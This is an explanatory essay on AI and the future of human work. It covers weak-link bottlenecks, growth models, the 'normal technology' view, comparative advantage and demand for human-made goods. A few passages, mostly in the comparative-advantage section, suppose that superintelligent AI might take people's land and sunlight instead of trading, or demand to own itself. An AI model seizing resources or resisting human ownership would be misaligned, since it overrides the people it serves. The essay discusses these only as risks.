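When the other nine steps each have a 0.8 chance of success, a person who improves from 0.8 to 0.9 on the remaining step adds about 0.013 to the overall chance of success. If AI takes over those nine steps and does each at 0.99, the same improvement adds about 0.091. For a product that sells for $1,000, that raises the value of the improvement from about $13 per attempt to about $91.

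Kremer used this effect to explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at high-street banks. Firms with the best people on the other steps will pay the most for a good person on the remaining step. When the steps come one after another, the best workers do the final ones, because a mistake there ruins more finished work. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands.

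However, suppose AI learns to do the tenth step at 0.99 too. Keeping a person there at 0.9 then lowers the chance of success by about 0.082, which costs the firm about $82 per attempt on average. This loss grows as the other steps become more reliable. Unless using the AI for the tenth step costs more than that, the firm would do better without the person, even if the person worked for free.

*Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) states the general result that automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for human work on the rest, but automating every step lowers demand for human work.

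### Jobs that AI can mostly do

Partial automation can also help workers by giving them more time for the tasks that remain. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks. Someone with 40 hours for ten tasks has four hours for each, but if AI does nine of them, the worker can spend all 40 on the tenth and do it better. Labour income can therefore rise. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when a job's tasks are complements, the usual measures of its exposure to AI, which average the risk over the tasks, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

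Radiologists are the best-known example. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more of them, and they earn more. In slides for a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones explained that radiologists do much more than read scans. He expected Uber drivers to fare worse, because a self-driving car does their whole job.

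People don't necessarily keep even the steps they do better than AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work in which AI can do several steps in a row before a person checks the result. Suppose AI gathers data, analyses it and drafts a report, getting each step right 80% of the time. Each check takes a person 20 minutes, and AI starts again after a failed check. If each step is checked separately, getting one right takes 25 minutes of checking on average. The person could do the analysis unaided in 15 minutes, so they seem the better choice for it.

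But if the person does the analysis, the data and the draft each need a separate check, and the total is 65 minutes. If AI does all three steps and the person checks only the finished report, AI succeeds 51% of the time, and the checking takes 39 minutes on average. The firm should give the analysis to AI, provided the final check catches mistakes made earlier.

Demirer and colleagues found signs of this in data on how people use Anthropic's AI. When similar steps occurred in different workflows, AI was more likely to do the step where it also did the neighbouring ones. This is what the model predicts, though some of the pattern may reflect which teams like using AI.

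### The slowest part of the economy

The same argument applies to whole economies. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol observed that a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to perform as when it was written, while a factory worker makes far more per hour than before. Musicians' pay still has to rise, or they would leave for other jobs, so concerts become expensive compared with manufactured goods, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. Work that doesn't get more productive takes up a growing share of spending if people can't easily do without it.

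In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the tasks that hold back everything else "weak links". Desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, but Jones points out that the people using them are not 100 million times more productive, because they still have to decide what to calculate.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, worked out how much richer the economy would become if machines could do some of its tasks in unlimited amounts and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share *s* of the economy, total output is multiplied by:

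(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

Here *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When *σ* is 0, no amount of one task can make up for less of another, and when it is 1 or above, unlimited output of a single task would make total output unlimited. Software is about 2% of the US economy, and Jones and Tonetti put intellectual work at about a third.

| *σ* | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited intellectual work |
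|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3. At that figure, even if AI could do an unlimited amount of every intellectual task, the economy would grow by only a fifth, because people would still have to do the physical work. But the calculation assumes nothing else changes, and an unlimited supply of AI engineers would probably design better robots for the physical work.

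Their full model therefore lets automation produce new ideas, which lead to more automation. If 5% of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, assumed to be 0.5% a year. Their examples of tasks that people will probably do for decades include running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. With 5% of tasks left to people, workers would end up with nearly all the income, because only their work would still be scarce. If machines can do every task, growth explodes and the income goes to the owners of the machines.

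If automation continues at its historical pace, these futures look the same for about 75 years. Slow growth in the next few decades would therefore not show that people have a permanent place in the economy.

The timing is also very uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks had been automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". From those estimates they calculated that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation happened at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

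Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement about future growth to weak links. In Jones's fastest scenario, where all machines improve as quickly as computers have, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts at least 30% because he or she expects automation to happen earlier.

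Weak links may also fail to protect workers' share of income. In the model from *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve by learning from data and take over new tasks quickly enough to outweigh Baumol's effect, so the share going to the owners of machines keeps rising.

Even where people do hold back progress, they may not hold it back much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI research. If AI can do a share *α* of the research tasks and has unlimited computing power, the most that *L* human researchers can achieve with it is:

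*L* × (1 − *α*)^(−1/(1 − *σ*))

With *σ* at 0.3, automating 90% of the tasks could multiply research output by up to 27, and automating 99% could multiply it by about 720, partly because all the researchers would move to the remaining tasks. The researchers would be indispensable, but research could still go hundreds of times faster than without AI.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), is the best-known account of a future in which people keep an important part of the work. Their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They used the phrase to describe current AI, to predict what AI will be like in the foreseeable future, and to advise people on how to treat it. They contrasted this view with the idea of AI as something like a separate species.

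Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is that AI changes society when people put it to use, which takes much longer than inventing it. Companies have to turn models into products, users have to learn to work with them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. They therefore expect the effects to take decades even if AI's abilities keep improving quickly. In a later guide to the essay, on their website AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that only evidence about how people use AI could count strongly against this view, and that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it.

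The guide also repeats a prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly those working in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. Professionals and bots nearly tied in summer 2026, which is consistent with this prediction, but the bots had been far behind a year earlier.

Narayanan developed the argument in a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul in July 2026. Software engineers decide what to build, write the code, and deliver it, which includes testing it, maintaining it, and being accountable for it. AI has mostly sped up the coding, which was perhaps a third of the work. If coding took no time and nothing else changed, engineers could finish only one and a half times as many projects.

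Narayanan expects AI to amplify what people can do, as a crane does for its operator. When engines replaced oars, ships still needed crews, but the crews steered and navigated instead of rowing. He expects similar new roles in evaluating AI for uses such as law and journalism, and in turning AI's scientific results into explanations people can understand. He notes that the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, though AI could translate almost as well as people nearly a decade ago.

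The translators are good evidence that demand for work can grow when it gets cheaper. But in all these examples people still do part of the job better than AI, and AI may eventually be able to fill the new roles too. Narayanan called evaluation very resistant to automation, but METR's November update showed AI getting better at designing evaluations.

Narayanan made an exception for a "discontinuity" that would make AI's future effects very different from its past ones. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this hasn't happened and isn't inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

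Narayanan doubts that even this would suddenly put everyone out of work, because improving an AI doesn't remove the obstacles outside it. New medicines would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. But he accepts that in "some distant future" people might no longer be able to keep ahead of AI working alone. He and Kapoor also say they don't know what will follow the world they describe. Their view supports the claim that AI will need people for a long time, but not that it always will.

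### What could keep part of the work for people

AI will always need people for some part of the work only if there is a necessary step it can never do, or if law, custom or cost keeps people doing such a step. If AI did every kind of intellectual work better than the best person, it could do every intellectual step, and only law, custom or cost could keep people doing any of them.

AI could still be unable to do physical steps if robots lagged behind. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), if computing power grows without limit, human labour lasts only if there is at least one essential physical task that machines can never do. The economist Pascual Restrepo assumes there is no such task, so in his model machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, which must expand or become ever more expensive if the economy is to keep growing.

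Weak links don't have to involve human work. A clinical trial is slow mainly because diseases and side effects take time to develop. It needs patients, but an AI could design it and analyse the results. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives the example of land, which AI can't create. A shortage of land could slow growth for a century without creating any jobs. So evidence that AI will transform the economy slowly is not, by itself, evidence that people will stay useful.

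People could keep jobs that AI does better if AI costs more than they do. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a response to Restrepo, cites an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do. The analysis estimated that employing people would still make economic sense for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But AI is already far cheaper than people for some intellectual work, such as the physics calculations done by GPT-6 Astra.

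### How long such barriers have lasted

Earlier technologies often took decades to spread after they first worked. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but American factories didn't finish converting to electricity until the 1940s, as Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate. Driverless cars completed a desert race organised by a US defence agency in 2005, and more than 20 years later most cars still have drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

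Laws that require a person to do a job can last just as long. From 1865, British law required someone to walk in front of a self-propelled road vehicle, and Parliament didn't exempt light vehicles until 1896. Oregon banned drivers from filling their own petrol tanks in 1951 and didn't fully lift the ban until 2023. The ban kept pump attendants in work for more than 70 years, although almost any driver could have done the job.

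AI might overcome some of these barriers faster than earlier technologies did. Factory owners needed years to work out how to arrange a building around electric motors. An AI that was better than people at management and engineering could plan such changes itself, although people or robots would still have to move the machines. Keeping people in a job may also cost much more than it did at Oregon's petrol stations. A firm that loses $82 to human mistakes on every $1,000 product has a strong reason to lobby against a law requiring human workers, or to move to a country without one.

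Barriers of this kind last longest where people want to keep them. Narayanan said in his keynote that a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be "already dystopian", even if the AI had good aims, and he wants policy to prevent it. Such a policy could keep people in charge of companies after AI had become better at running them, but they would be in charge because the policy gave them authority, not because their work improved the results.

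## The reply from comparative advantage

Some economists accept that AI may become better than people at every task but still think people could earn good wages without laws reserving work for them. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that keeps a slow kitchen porter in work beside a head chef who washes dishes faster. However bad people were at everything, using a person for some tasks would mean giving up less than using AI.

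### From wine and cloth to AI

The economist David Ricardo explained the principle in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), using trade between England and Portugal. In his example, a year's supply of cloth takes 100 workers in England and 90 in Portugal, and a year's supply of wine takes 120 in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal is better at making both. But if they swap English cloth for Portuguese wine, Portugal gets its cloth for the work of 80 people instead of 90, and England gets its wine for the work of 100 instead of 120.

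In a footnote, Ricardo applied the idea to two men who can both make shoes and hats. One is a fifth better at making hats and a third better at making shoes, so both gain if he makes only shoes and the other makes hats.

Noah Smith (2024), an economics blogger, extended the argument to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which he reposted in 2026 with clarifications. In his main example, an AI can use a given amount of computing power to provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. Anyone who wanted the AI as a doctor would have to outbid those who wanted it for engineering, and so pay $2,000 for an appointment worth $1,000. The AI therefore does the engineering and the human doctor sees the patient, even though the AI's appointment would be worth five times as much.

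In the repost, Smith stressed that he had only called it *possible* that people will always have plentiful, high-paying jobs, though the original essay added "perhaps even likely". Many readers had thought he was promising good jobs for everyone. One reason people might keep such jobs is a limit on the total amount of AI that doesn't also limit people. His examples were a shortage of compute and restrictions on the energy and land that data centres can use. He supports some restrictions of this kind.

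Comparative advantage explains only why there would be jobs. Smith's case for high pay depends on a separate assumption, that AI would make society extremely rich. He argued that in a country where the average income was $10 million, rich people wouldn't hesitate to pay $300 for a haircut.

Susskind reached a similar conclusion about jobs, under the name "general equilibrium limits". General equilibrium is the state of an economy once prices in all its markets have adjusted to one another. Firms choose between people and machines on cost as well as ability. Robots can already fold laundry better than a cleaner, but the cleaner is cheaper. Susskind argued that even if machines became better at everything, leaving people idle would be wasteful, so people might still do some tasks.

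### Analyses and summaries

A small example shows how much a person's work could be worth. In an hour, an AI can write 10 analyses or 20 summaries, and a person can write a tenth of an analysis or two summaries.

| | Analyses per hour | Summaries per hour | Opportunity cost of an analysis | Opportunity cost of a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 | 20 | 2 summaries | 0.5 analyses |
| Person | 0.1 | 2 | 20 summaries | 0.05 analyses |

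The AI is 100 times as fast as the person at analyses and 10 times as fast at summaries. But in the time it takes to write 20 summaries, the AI could write 10 analyses, so it gives up half an analysis for each summary. The person gives up only a twentieth of an analysis for each summary, so the person should write the summaries.

If a firm needs 16 summaries in an eight-hour day, and as many analyses as possible, it has three main options:

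| | Summaries | Analyses |
|---|---|---|
| The AI does everything | 16 | 72 |
| The AI writes the summaries and the person helps with analyses | 16 | 72.8 |
| The person writes the summaries and the AI writes the analyses | 16 | 80 |

At best, the person adds one analysis an hour, or eight a day, because the two summaries they write in an hour save the AI six minutes, which is enough time for it to write one analysis. The firm therefore won't pay more than one analysis an hour. The person won't accept less than a tenth of an analysis an hour, which is what they could write alone.

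If the AI becomes ten times faster at both tasks, the two summaries the person writes in an hour save it only 36 seconds. But it can write an analysis in that time, so the person's hour is still worth up to one analysis. This supports Noah Smith's reply to readers who said he underestimated how cheap compute would become. He argued that no amount of abundance makes comparative advantage irrelevant, because AI's other uses become more valuable too. The person does matter less to the firm, though. Their help used to raise the number of analyses from 72 to 80, or by 11%, and now raises it from 792 to 800, or by 1%.

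The gain from trade disappears if the AI instead becomes ten times faster at summaries alone. It can then write 10 analyses or 200 summaries in an hour, so a summary takes it a twentieth as long as an analysis, the same ratio as for the person. If the person writes two summaries for the AI, it saves enough time for a tenth of an analysis, which the person could have written directly. The most that an hour of the person's work can be worth has therefore fallen by nine-tenths.

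Ricardo noticed the same effect. If England became better at making wine, its trade with Portugal could stop, and after a large enough improvement the two countries might exchange roles. In the example, an AI that could write 400 summaries an hour should take over the summaries, and the person should write the analyses, which take them ten hours each. Smith worried about reversals like this. If AI took over medicine and people became the better choice again a decade later, the medical schools would have withered in the meantime.

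Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, defines a perfect substitute as something that replaces human work at the same rate in every task. The AI that writes 200 summaries an hour fits this definition, because it is 100 times as fast as the person at both tasks. Tabarrok thinks real AI won't, because its lead over people varies so much between tasks. Even people with and without university degrees are not perfect substitutes, according to research on wages.

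The International Center for Law & Economics' *Why humans are probably not headed for the glue factory* also argues that people will probably still have jobs. It concedes that if AI were a perfect substitute for people, any cost advantage would eventually push firms towards using only AI, but objects that this assumption leaves out large differences between tasks, industries and workers. AI is very unlikely to have exactly the same lead over people in every task. But a nearly equal lead could be enough to put people out of work, if the gain from hiring them were too small to justify the trouble.

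### Whether AI's time is scarce

The person in the example is worth hiring only because the AI can be used for more valuable work during the six minutes this frees up. If the AI would sit idle during that time, hiring the person saves the firm little more than the cost of the electricity.

Simon Lermen made a version of this objection in *Comparative advantage and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an app by Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind. The app divides work between ten people and ten AIs, and Lermen objected that companies can run as many AIs as they want. A commenter in *What about the horses*, a discussion of Tabarrok's argument, estimated that a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce, while a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes.

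Noah Smith answers that compute is finite at any moment, however fast companies add to it. Even an AI that takes 20 minutes to start needs a chip, and somebody else may want that chip. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* makes the same point, that compute limits AI as time limits people. This is a good answer for any one moment, but over several years companies can build more chips, and may take energy and land from human uses to run them.

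Ricardo's example has a similar weakness. He wrote that if England's cloth-making capital and workers moved to Portugal, so that Portugal made both the wine and the cloth, English investors and consumers in both countries would gain. He expected most investors to keep their money at home because they distrusted foreign governments and were attached to their own country. The economist Roy Ruffin calls this immobility the key assumption behind Ricardo's law. An investor choosing between a data centre and an office of human workers may not feel any such attachment to the workers.

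Smith accepts that the argument needs a limit of this kind. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, an email exchange from March 2024, the blogger Steve Newman asked why anyone who only wanted to maximise wealth would feed and house human workers instead of building more chip factories. Smith replied that the answer depends on technology, but that a law could protect human jobs by limiting how much energy data centres use. The two agreed that with no natural or legal limit and no sharing of wealth, many people could end up destitute. Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced every kind of human skill.

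### Worse work and the cost of hiring

In the example, every summary is equally good, whoever wrote it. A real person's summaries might be worse as well as slower, and might leave out the most important sentence. Smith's medical example allows for this by valuing the human appointment at a fifth of the AI's. A patient with a sore throat may accept the cheaper human appointment. But if human doctors can't recognise a rare cancer, five appointments with them can't replace one with an AI that can.

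A mistake in one step can also ruin good work done in the others. In the earlier example of a product made in ten steps, putting a less reliable person on the last step cost the firm about $82 per attempt, even if that person worked for free. Comparative advantage would save that person's job only if the AI could earn more than $82 elsewhere in the time it would spend on the step.

Defenders can reply that firms give weaker workers the tasks where mistakes matter least. Econlib describes a weaver's apprentice in 19th-century Lancashire who was slower and clumsier than the master at everything. The apprentice prepared bobbins all day so that the master could stay at the loom. This suggests that if AI were better at everything, comparative advantage would tend to leave people with work where being worse did little harm, which probably wouldn't include difficult diagnoses.

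Employing somebody also takes effort, because someone has to explain the task, answer questions and correct the result. If the AI does this and it takes four minutes for every hour the person works, the AI saves only two of its six minutes, and the person's hour is worth a third of an analysis. If it takes seven minutes, the firm would do better without the person, even if the person worked for free. It could easily take that long, since checking a summary properly means reading the original document, which may be most of the work of summarising it.

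The cost of handing work over can outweigh comparative advantage, which is why the firm in an earlier example let AI do an analysis that a person could do faster. That example illustrated a model by Demirer and colleagues, who also found that firms used AI for less of the work when the steps suited to it were scattered through a workflow, even if the share of such steps was the same. This cost can therefore protect people while AI is good at some steps and bad at others. But the protection would disappear if AI were good at every step, because the steps suited to it would no longer be scattered.

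A defender could answer that AI would get better at managing people too. If it became ten times faster at briefing and correcting people, and at both kinds of writing, four minutes of supervision would shrink to 24 seconds. The AI would still keep a third of the time it saved, and the person's hour would still be worth a third of an analysis. But the person would still take half an hour to write each summary, which the AI could write in 18 seconds, and any work that depended on the summary would have to wait.

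### Trading or taking

The argument from comparative advantage also assumes that the two sides would trade at all, which requires each to offer something the other wants. Lermen doubts that AI far more intelligent than people would trade with them. In Krier's app, people do best by making artisan crafts and furniture and giving one another therapy, and Lermen argues that an AI would want none of these.

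This matters less if people own the AI. The trade is then between people, and the owner of a data centre may want furniture or therapy even if the AI has no use for either. Tabarrok expects owners to spend much of their new wealth on things that people can produce. Noah Smith's argument also assumes human ownership, and he listed AI demanding to own itself among his worries.

Lermen's other objection is that the stronger side might take what it wants instead of trading. One reader replied that trade usually fails because the two sides can't coordinate, not because one is much stronger. In the reader's example, people would give mosquitoes stored blood if the mosquitoes agreed to stop biting, but mosquitoes can't make agreements. An AI and a person could at least discuss terms.

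But trade may not be the stronger side's best option, even when it is possible. As another reader pointed out, the principle compares trading only with leaving each other alone. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. If an AI could do more than people can with the land and sunlight they use, it might gain more by taking those resources than by trading.

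The readers also argued about the European colonists in North America. One pointed out that the colonists traded furs and deerskins with Native Americans on a large scale, and that Native American shell beads called wampum were at times legal currency in Massachusetts. Lermen replied that this trade was minor compared with the theft. Either way, profitable trade didn't stop the colonists from taking Native Americans' land. Enforceable property rights would protect people from AI, and so would AI that wouldn't take their property even if it could, but comparative advantage provides neither.

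### A worthwhile trade and a living wage

If all these conditions hold, Ricardo's principle implies that some trade would leave both sides better off than no trade, but it doesn't determine the price. In the example, the person could earn anything from a tenth of an analysis to one analysis an hour.

The actual wage depends on how many summaries customers want. If customers want more than people can write, AI writes the rest, and people can charge as much as the AI's time would cost, which is one analysis an hour. If people can write more summaries than customers want, some of them have to write analyses instead, and competition lowers everyone's wage to a tenth of an analysis an hour.

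Even the higher wage might not be enough to live on, because the example works the same way whether an analysis sells for $50 or five cents. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) presents a model of a whole economy in which the wages of workers whom AI can replace are tied to the price of AI. In the model, those wages fall while AI is spreading but can recover later.

Some people may not get a job at all. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms bidding for different types of people, who turn down any job that pays less than they could get without it. In one example, three of the four types get an acceptable offer and the fourth doesn't. In another, people who are good at coordinating others stay in work as AI improves, even though AI is far better at the work itself. Their pay falls but remains above what they could get elsewhere. But in that example, these people have a coordination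 score of 0.9 and AI has only 0.2. If AI outdid people in every intellectual field, it would also be better at coordination, and they would lose this advantage.

Several defenders accept that the principle doesn't guarantee a living wage. Econlib writes that the principle "says nothing about how the benefits are distributed", and Susskind warns that people might be left with some tasks but not enough pay to live on. In some of his models, wages fall to zero as people crowd into fewer and fewer tasks. Smith therefore went too far when he wrote in the repost that, given limits specific to AI, comparative advantage "will make sure humans still have good jobs". A job at five cents an hour makes both sides better off if the worker could otherwise earn nothing, but the worker couldn't live on it.

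## The reply that human work is wanted for its own sake

People could still earn good wages from work that AI does better if buyers wanted a person to have done it. Susskind calls this demand a "preference limit" on automation. A separate claim, like Mudd's about learning, is that thinking is worth doing even when nobody needs the result. Someone who solves a crossword, for example, earns nothing and could read the answers in the next day's paper.

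Susskind describes several reasons for preferring a person. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel care that a human painted the ceiling. Sports fans enjoy seeing how far people can push themselves. A dying patient may want a companion who shares their feelings, not just one who recognises them. But Susskind warns against mistaking the way people used to do a job for what customers wanted from it. Shoppers may have liked friendly cashiers, but many now use the automatic checkout.

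### What buyers say and what they pay for

In the survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for an AI equivalent. Labels also affect how much people like a work. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of online book reviews, describes an experiment in which 565 people found identical paintings less beautiful and less meaningful when the paintings were labelled as AI-generated.

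But people don't have to spend money to answer a survey or give a low rating. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested the preference with real money. Participants received a plain computer game, such as a version of Tetris, and could improve it by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI programmer. For comparison, an AI model sent the same programmer one instruction and couldn't test the result. Participants then stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play somebody else's improved game instead of the plain one.

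Buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human ones. Conlon and Schwardmann also recruited 180 people with creative jobs, 51 of them from the video game industry, and buyers offered less for their games than for the AI's too. Across the whole experiment, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents among buyers who didn't know who had designed each game and 6.0 cents among those who did. The difference between those two leads could easily be due to chance. Buyers paid no more for a human's game when they knew that the money would go to its designer.

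The experiment is strong evidence against a general preference for human work, but it tested a weak form of human involvement. The human designers had an AI do their programming, so buyers could learn from the labels only whether a person had directed the AI. Someone who would pay extra for a hand-carved chair might not care who instructed a carving machine. People also play a one-minute game for fun rather than to find out what somebody else felt. Conlon and Schwardmann were unsure how far their results apply to music or books, where fans follow particular stars.

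In music, however, listeners seem to prefer human work. The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which on peak days is more than half of all uploads, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Yet these tracks get only 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer estimates that about 85% of those streams are fraudulent, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*, so genuine plays of AI music would make up only about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

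Deezer's own policies partly explain why the share is so low. The company has kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations, and it took them off its playlists to see how many people chose to hear them, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. Comparing uploads with streams is also unfair to AI music, because the streams include decades of familiar songs, and most new songs by people find few listeners too. The figures show that few people go looking for AI music, but not that listeners would object if Deezer played it to them.

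Deezer plans to introduce a switch by the end of 2026 that removes AI music from a user's searches. In a survey mentioned by Song Tae-seop (2026), writing for the Korean news site Wikitree, 45% of users wanted to filter out AI music. The number who turn the switch on may be better evidence than the survey of how strong that preference is.

### When buyers can't tell the difference

People can earn money from a preference for human work only if buyers can recognise that work. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed a test in which 11,123 people judged which of 50 pictures a person had made; 26 were by AI. The median participant got 60% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

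People tended to think a person had made their favourite picture. They thought so 76.6% of the time, while other participants thought so of the same pictures only 54.6% of the time. This was equally true when AI had made the favourite. Even among the people most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, not far below the 52% expected by chance. At least a third of this group had an AI favourite that they believed a person had made.

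Chen and colleagues couldn't establish whether people liked pictures because they seemed to be made by a person, or thought a person had made them because they liked them. Either way, buyers who mistake an AI picture for a person's work can satisfy their taste for human art without paying an artist.

Doubt also hurts honest sellers. Suppose a listener would pay $2 extra for a song by a person, and such a song costs $1.50 more to produce than one by AI. If the listener trusts the label, the sale is worthwhile. If half the songs labelled as human are by AI, the label is worth only $1 to the listener, which doesn't cover the musician's extra cost. Honest musicians would then leave the market, making the label even less reliable.

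Reliable certificates or detection software like Deezer's could prevent this, and so could working in front of the customer. The audience at a string quartet's concert can see that the players are human, at least until robots can pass for people. The preference is therefore likely to protect live performance better than recordings, and a portrait painted at a sitting better than one ordered online.

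### When AI is much better or cheaper

Even a buyer who knows which version is human has to decide what the difference is worth. Suppose *h* is the extra value that a buyer puts on having a person do the work. The buyer should choose the person when:

*h* > (*v*ₐ − *v*ₚ) + (*p*ₚ − *p*ₐ)

Here *v*ₐ and *v*ₚ are the values of the AI's result and the person's result, ignoring who made them, and *p*ₐ and *p*ₚ are their prices. Suppose a painter charges $300 for a portrait, while an AI portrait costs $5 and is a better likeness, which is worth an extra $50 to the buyer. The buyer should choose the painter only if having a person paint it is worth more than $345 to them.

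Making AI cheaper can't raise the threshold much, because even a free AI portrait would raise it by only $5. Improvements in quality have no such limit. If the AI's portrait became so good that it was worth $500 more than the painter's, the threshold would be $795 at the original prices. Rising incomes could help the painter, since a rich buyer may be happy to pay that much. But few people, however rich, would accept a worse cancer diagnosis in order to have a human doctor.

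Tastes may change too. Susskind suggests that people might come to prefer some music *because* an AI composed it, out of wonder at what the machine could do. Restrepo also doubts that demand for the "human touch" will protect much work.

The preference for human work is safest where a better machine wouldn't improve the product. In Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), the scientists Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer point out that a Bugatti Chiron could cover a marathon course in about 12 minutes. Sebastian Sawe won the marathon in London in 1 hour, 59 minutes and 30 seconds, and nobody thought less of him because a car could have done it faster.

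Chess has survived an enormous gap of the same kind. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is the highest any person has achieved, and the best programs are above 3600, according to Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*. By the standard rating formula, a player who is 718 points weaker should expect to score:

1/(1 + 10^(718/400)) ≈ 0.016

A draw counts as half a point, so Carlsen at his best could hope for about three draws in 100 games against a top chess program. This estimate is rough because people and programs get their ratings against different opponents. Yet more people play chess now than ever before, and Chess.com has passed 150 million members. Top players no longer improve a program's moves by working with it, but they train with programs and still play each other.

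### How many people it could employ

Few of those 150 million members earn anything from chess. A popular activity may support only a few professionals, because millions of people can watch the same game between two players. The number of jobs depends on how much human time each customer uses.

Suppose a town has 100 adults, and each wants 30 hours of paid work a week, or 3,000 hours in all. If each also pays for five hours a week of somebody's undivided attention, such as music lessons or massage, that creates 500 hours of work, enough for about 17 jobs. If they instead spend those five hours at solo concerts with an audience of 100, the town needs only five hours of performing a week. Personal attention alone would give everyone full employment only if each adult bought 30 hours of it a week.

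Making goods by hand could take up more of people's working time, because a customer doesn't have to be present while somebody makes a table. The watch industry shows both the promise and the limits of such work. In 1969 Seiko introduced the first quartz watch, which kept far better time than any mechanical one. Kempes and Krakauer write that Swiss watchmakers recovered by making increasingly ingenious mechanical watches. Many now contain a tourbillon, a device invented in 1795 to correct for the effect of gravity on pocket watches. In a wristwatch, it mostly shows off the maker's skill.

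But the Swiss watch industry employed about 90,000 people in 1970 and a little over 30,000 by the mid-1980s. Employment has since grown to more than 60,000, partly because the industry sells expensive watches to rich customers around the world. Those customers mostly earned their money in other industries. If AI took over those industries too, demand for handmade watches would depend on who owned the AI.

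### Thinking that nobody needs

Kempes and Krakauer focus more on what science would mean to the people doing it. They compare superintelligent AI to an alien species that lands on Earth already knowing everything scientists hope to discover. Scientists would still have plenty to do, since learning what the aliens knew might take generations. On this view, the purpose of science is to understand the world, and people can't get that understanding just by having the answers.

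But science also has practical purposes. Unlike a marathon runner, who has no need to be at the finish line, a patient needs a cure and doesn't mind who finds it. A government that funds medical research to get treatments would have little reason to pay people to rediscover what an AI already knew.

On the Copernican view that Klowden and Tao prefer, people can value human thought without claiming that it is the best. People know that the Earth isn't the centre of the universe, but they still reasonably care more about it than about Neptune, because they live here. Likewise, a mathematician could accept that AI proves better theorems and still care most about what people understand. The comparison shows that the two attitudes are consistent, but it doesn't give someone indifferent to human mathematics a reason to care about it.

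This reply may also be hard to live by. Avital Balwit, who works for Anthropic's chief executive, wrote an article with Tyler Cowen in 2025 that is excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *How will AI change what it means to be human?* In the excerpt, she recalls priding herself on writing 2,000 words an hour, a skill she says Claude's speed has made obsolete. She sometimes takes a hard question to the AI instead of to her partner, whose brilliance is a large part of why they are together. Cowen has a tenured job and doesn't fear for his income, but he asks himself every day how he will stay relevant. For both of them, being useful was part of what made the work satisfying.

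The experiment with computer games suggests that people's enjoyment of their work may hold up better than their pride in it. Among the human designers, 87.5% at least moderately enjoyed the task. Conlon and Schwardmann had some of them watch the AI design a game before they designed their next one. Players found the games these designers then made more creative, but the designers took slightly less pride in them. Their enjoyment of the work did not change significantly. This is only a hint, because watching one brief demonstration is very different from being second best for a lifetime.

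Bostrom took the problem further in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines a world where technology can do everything people now do for a purpose. Even leisure could lose its point there. Someone who jogs to stay healthy could take a pill instead, and someone who studies to know French could have the knowledge put straight into their brain. Bostrom's answers include setting goals that only one's own effort can achieve, such as reaching a summit on foot when a helicopter could fly there.

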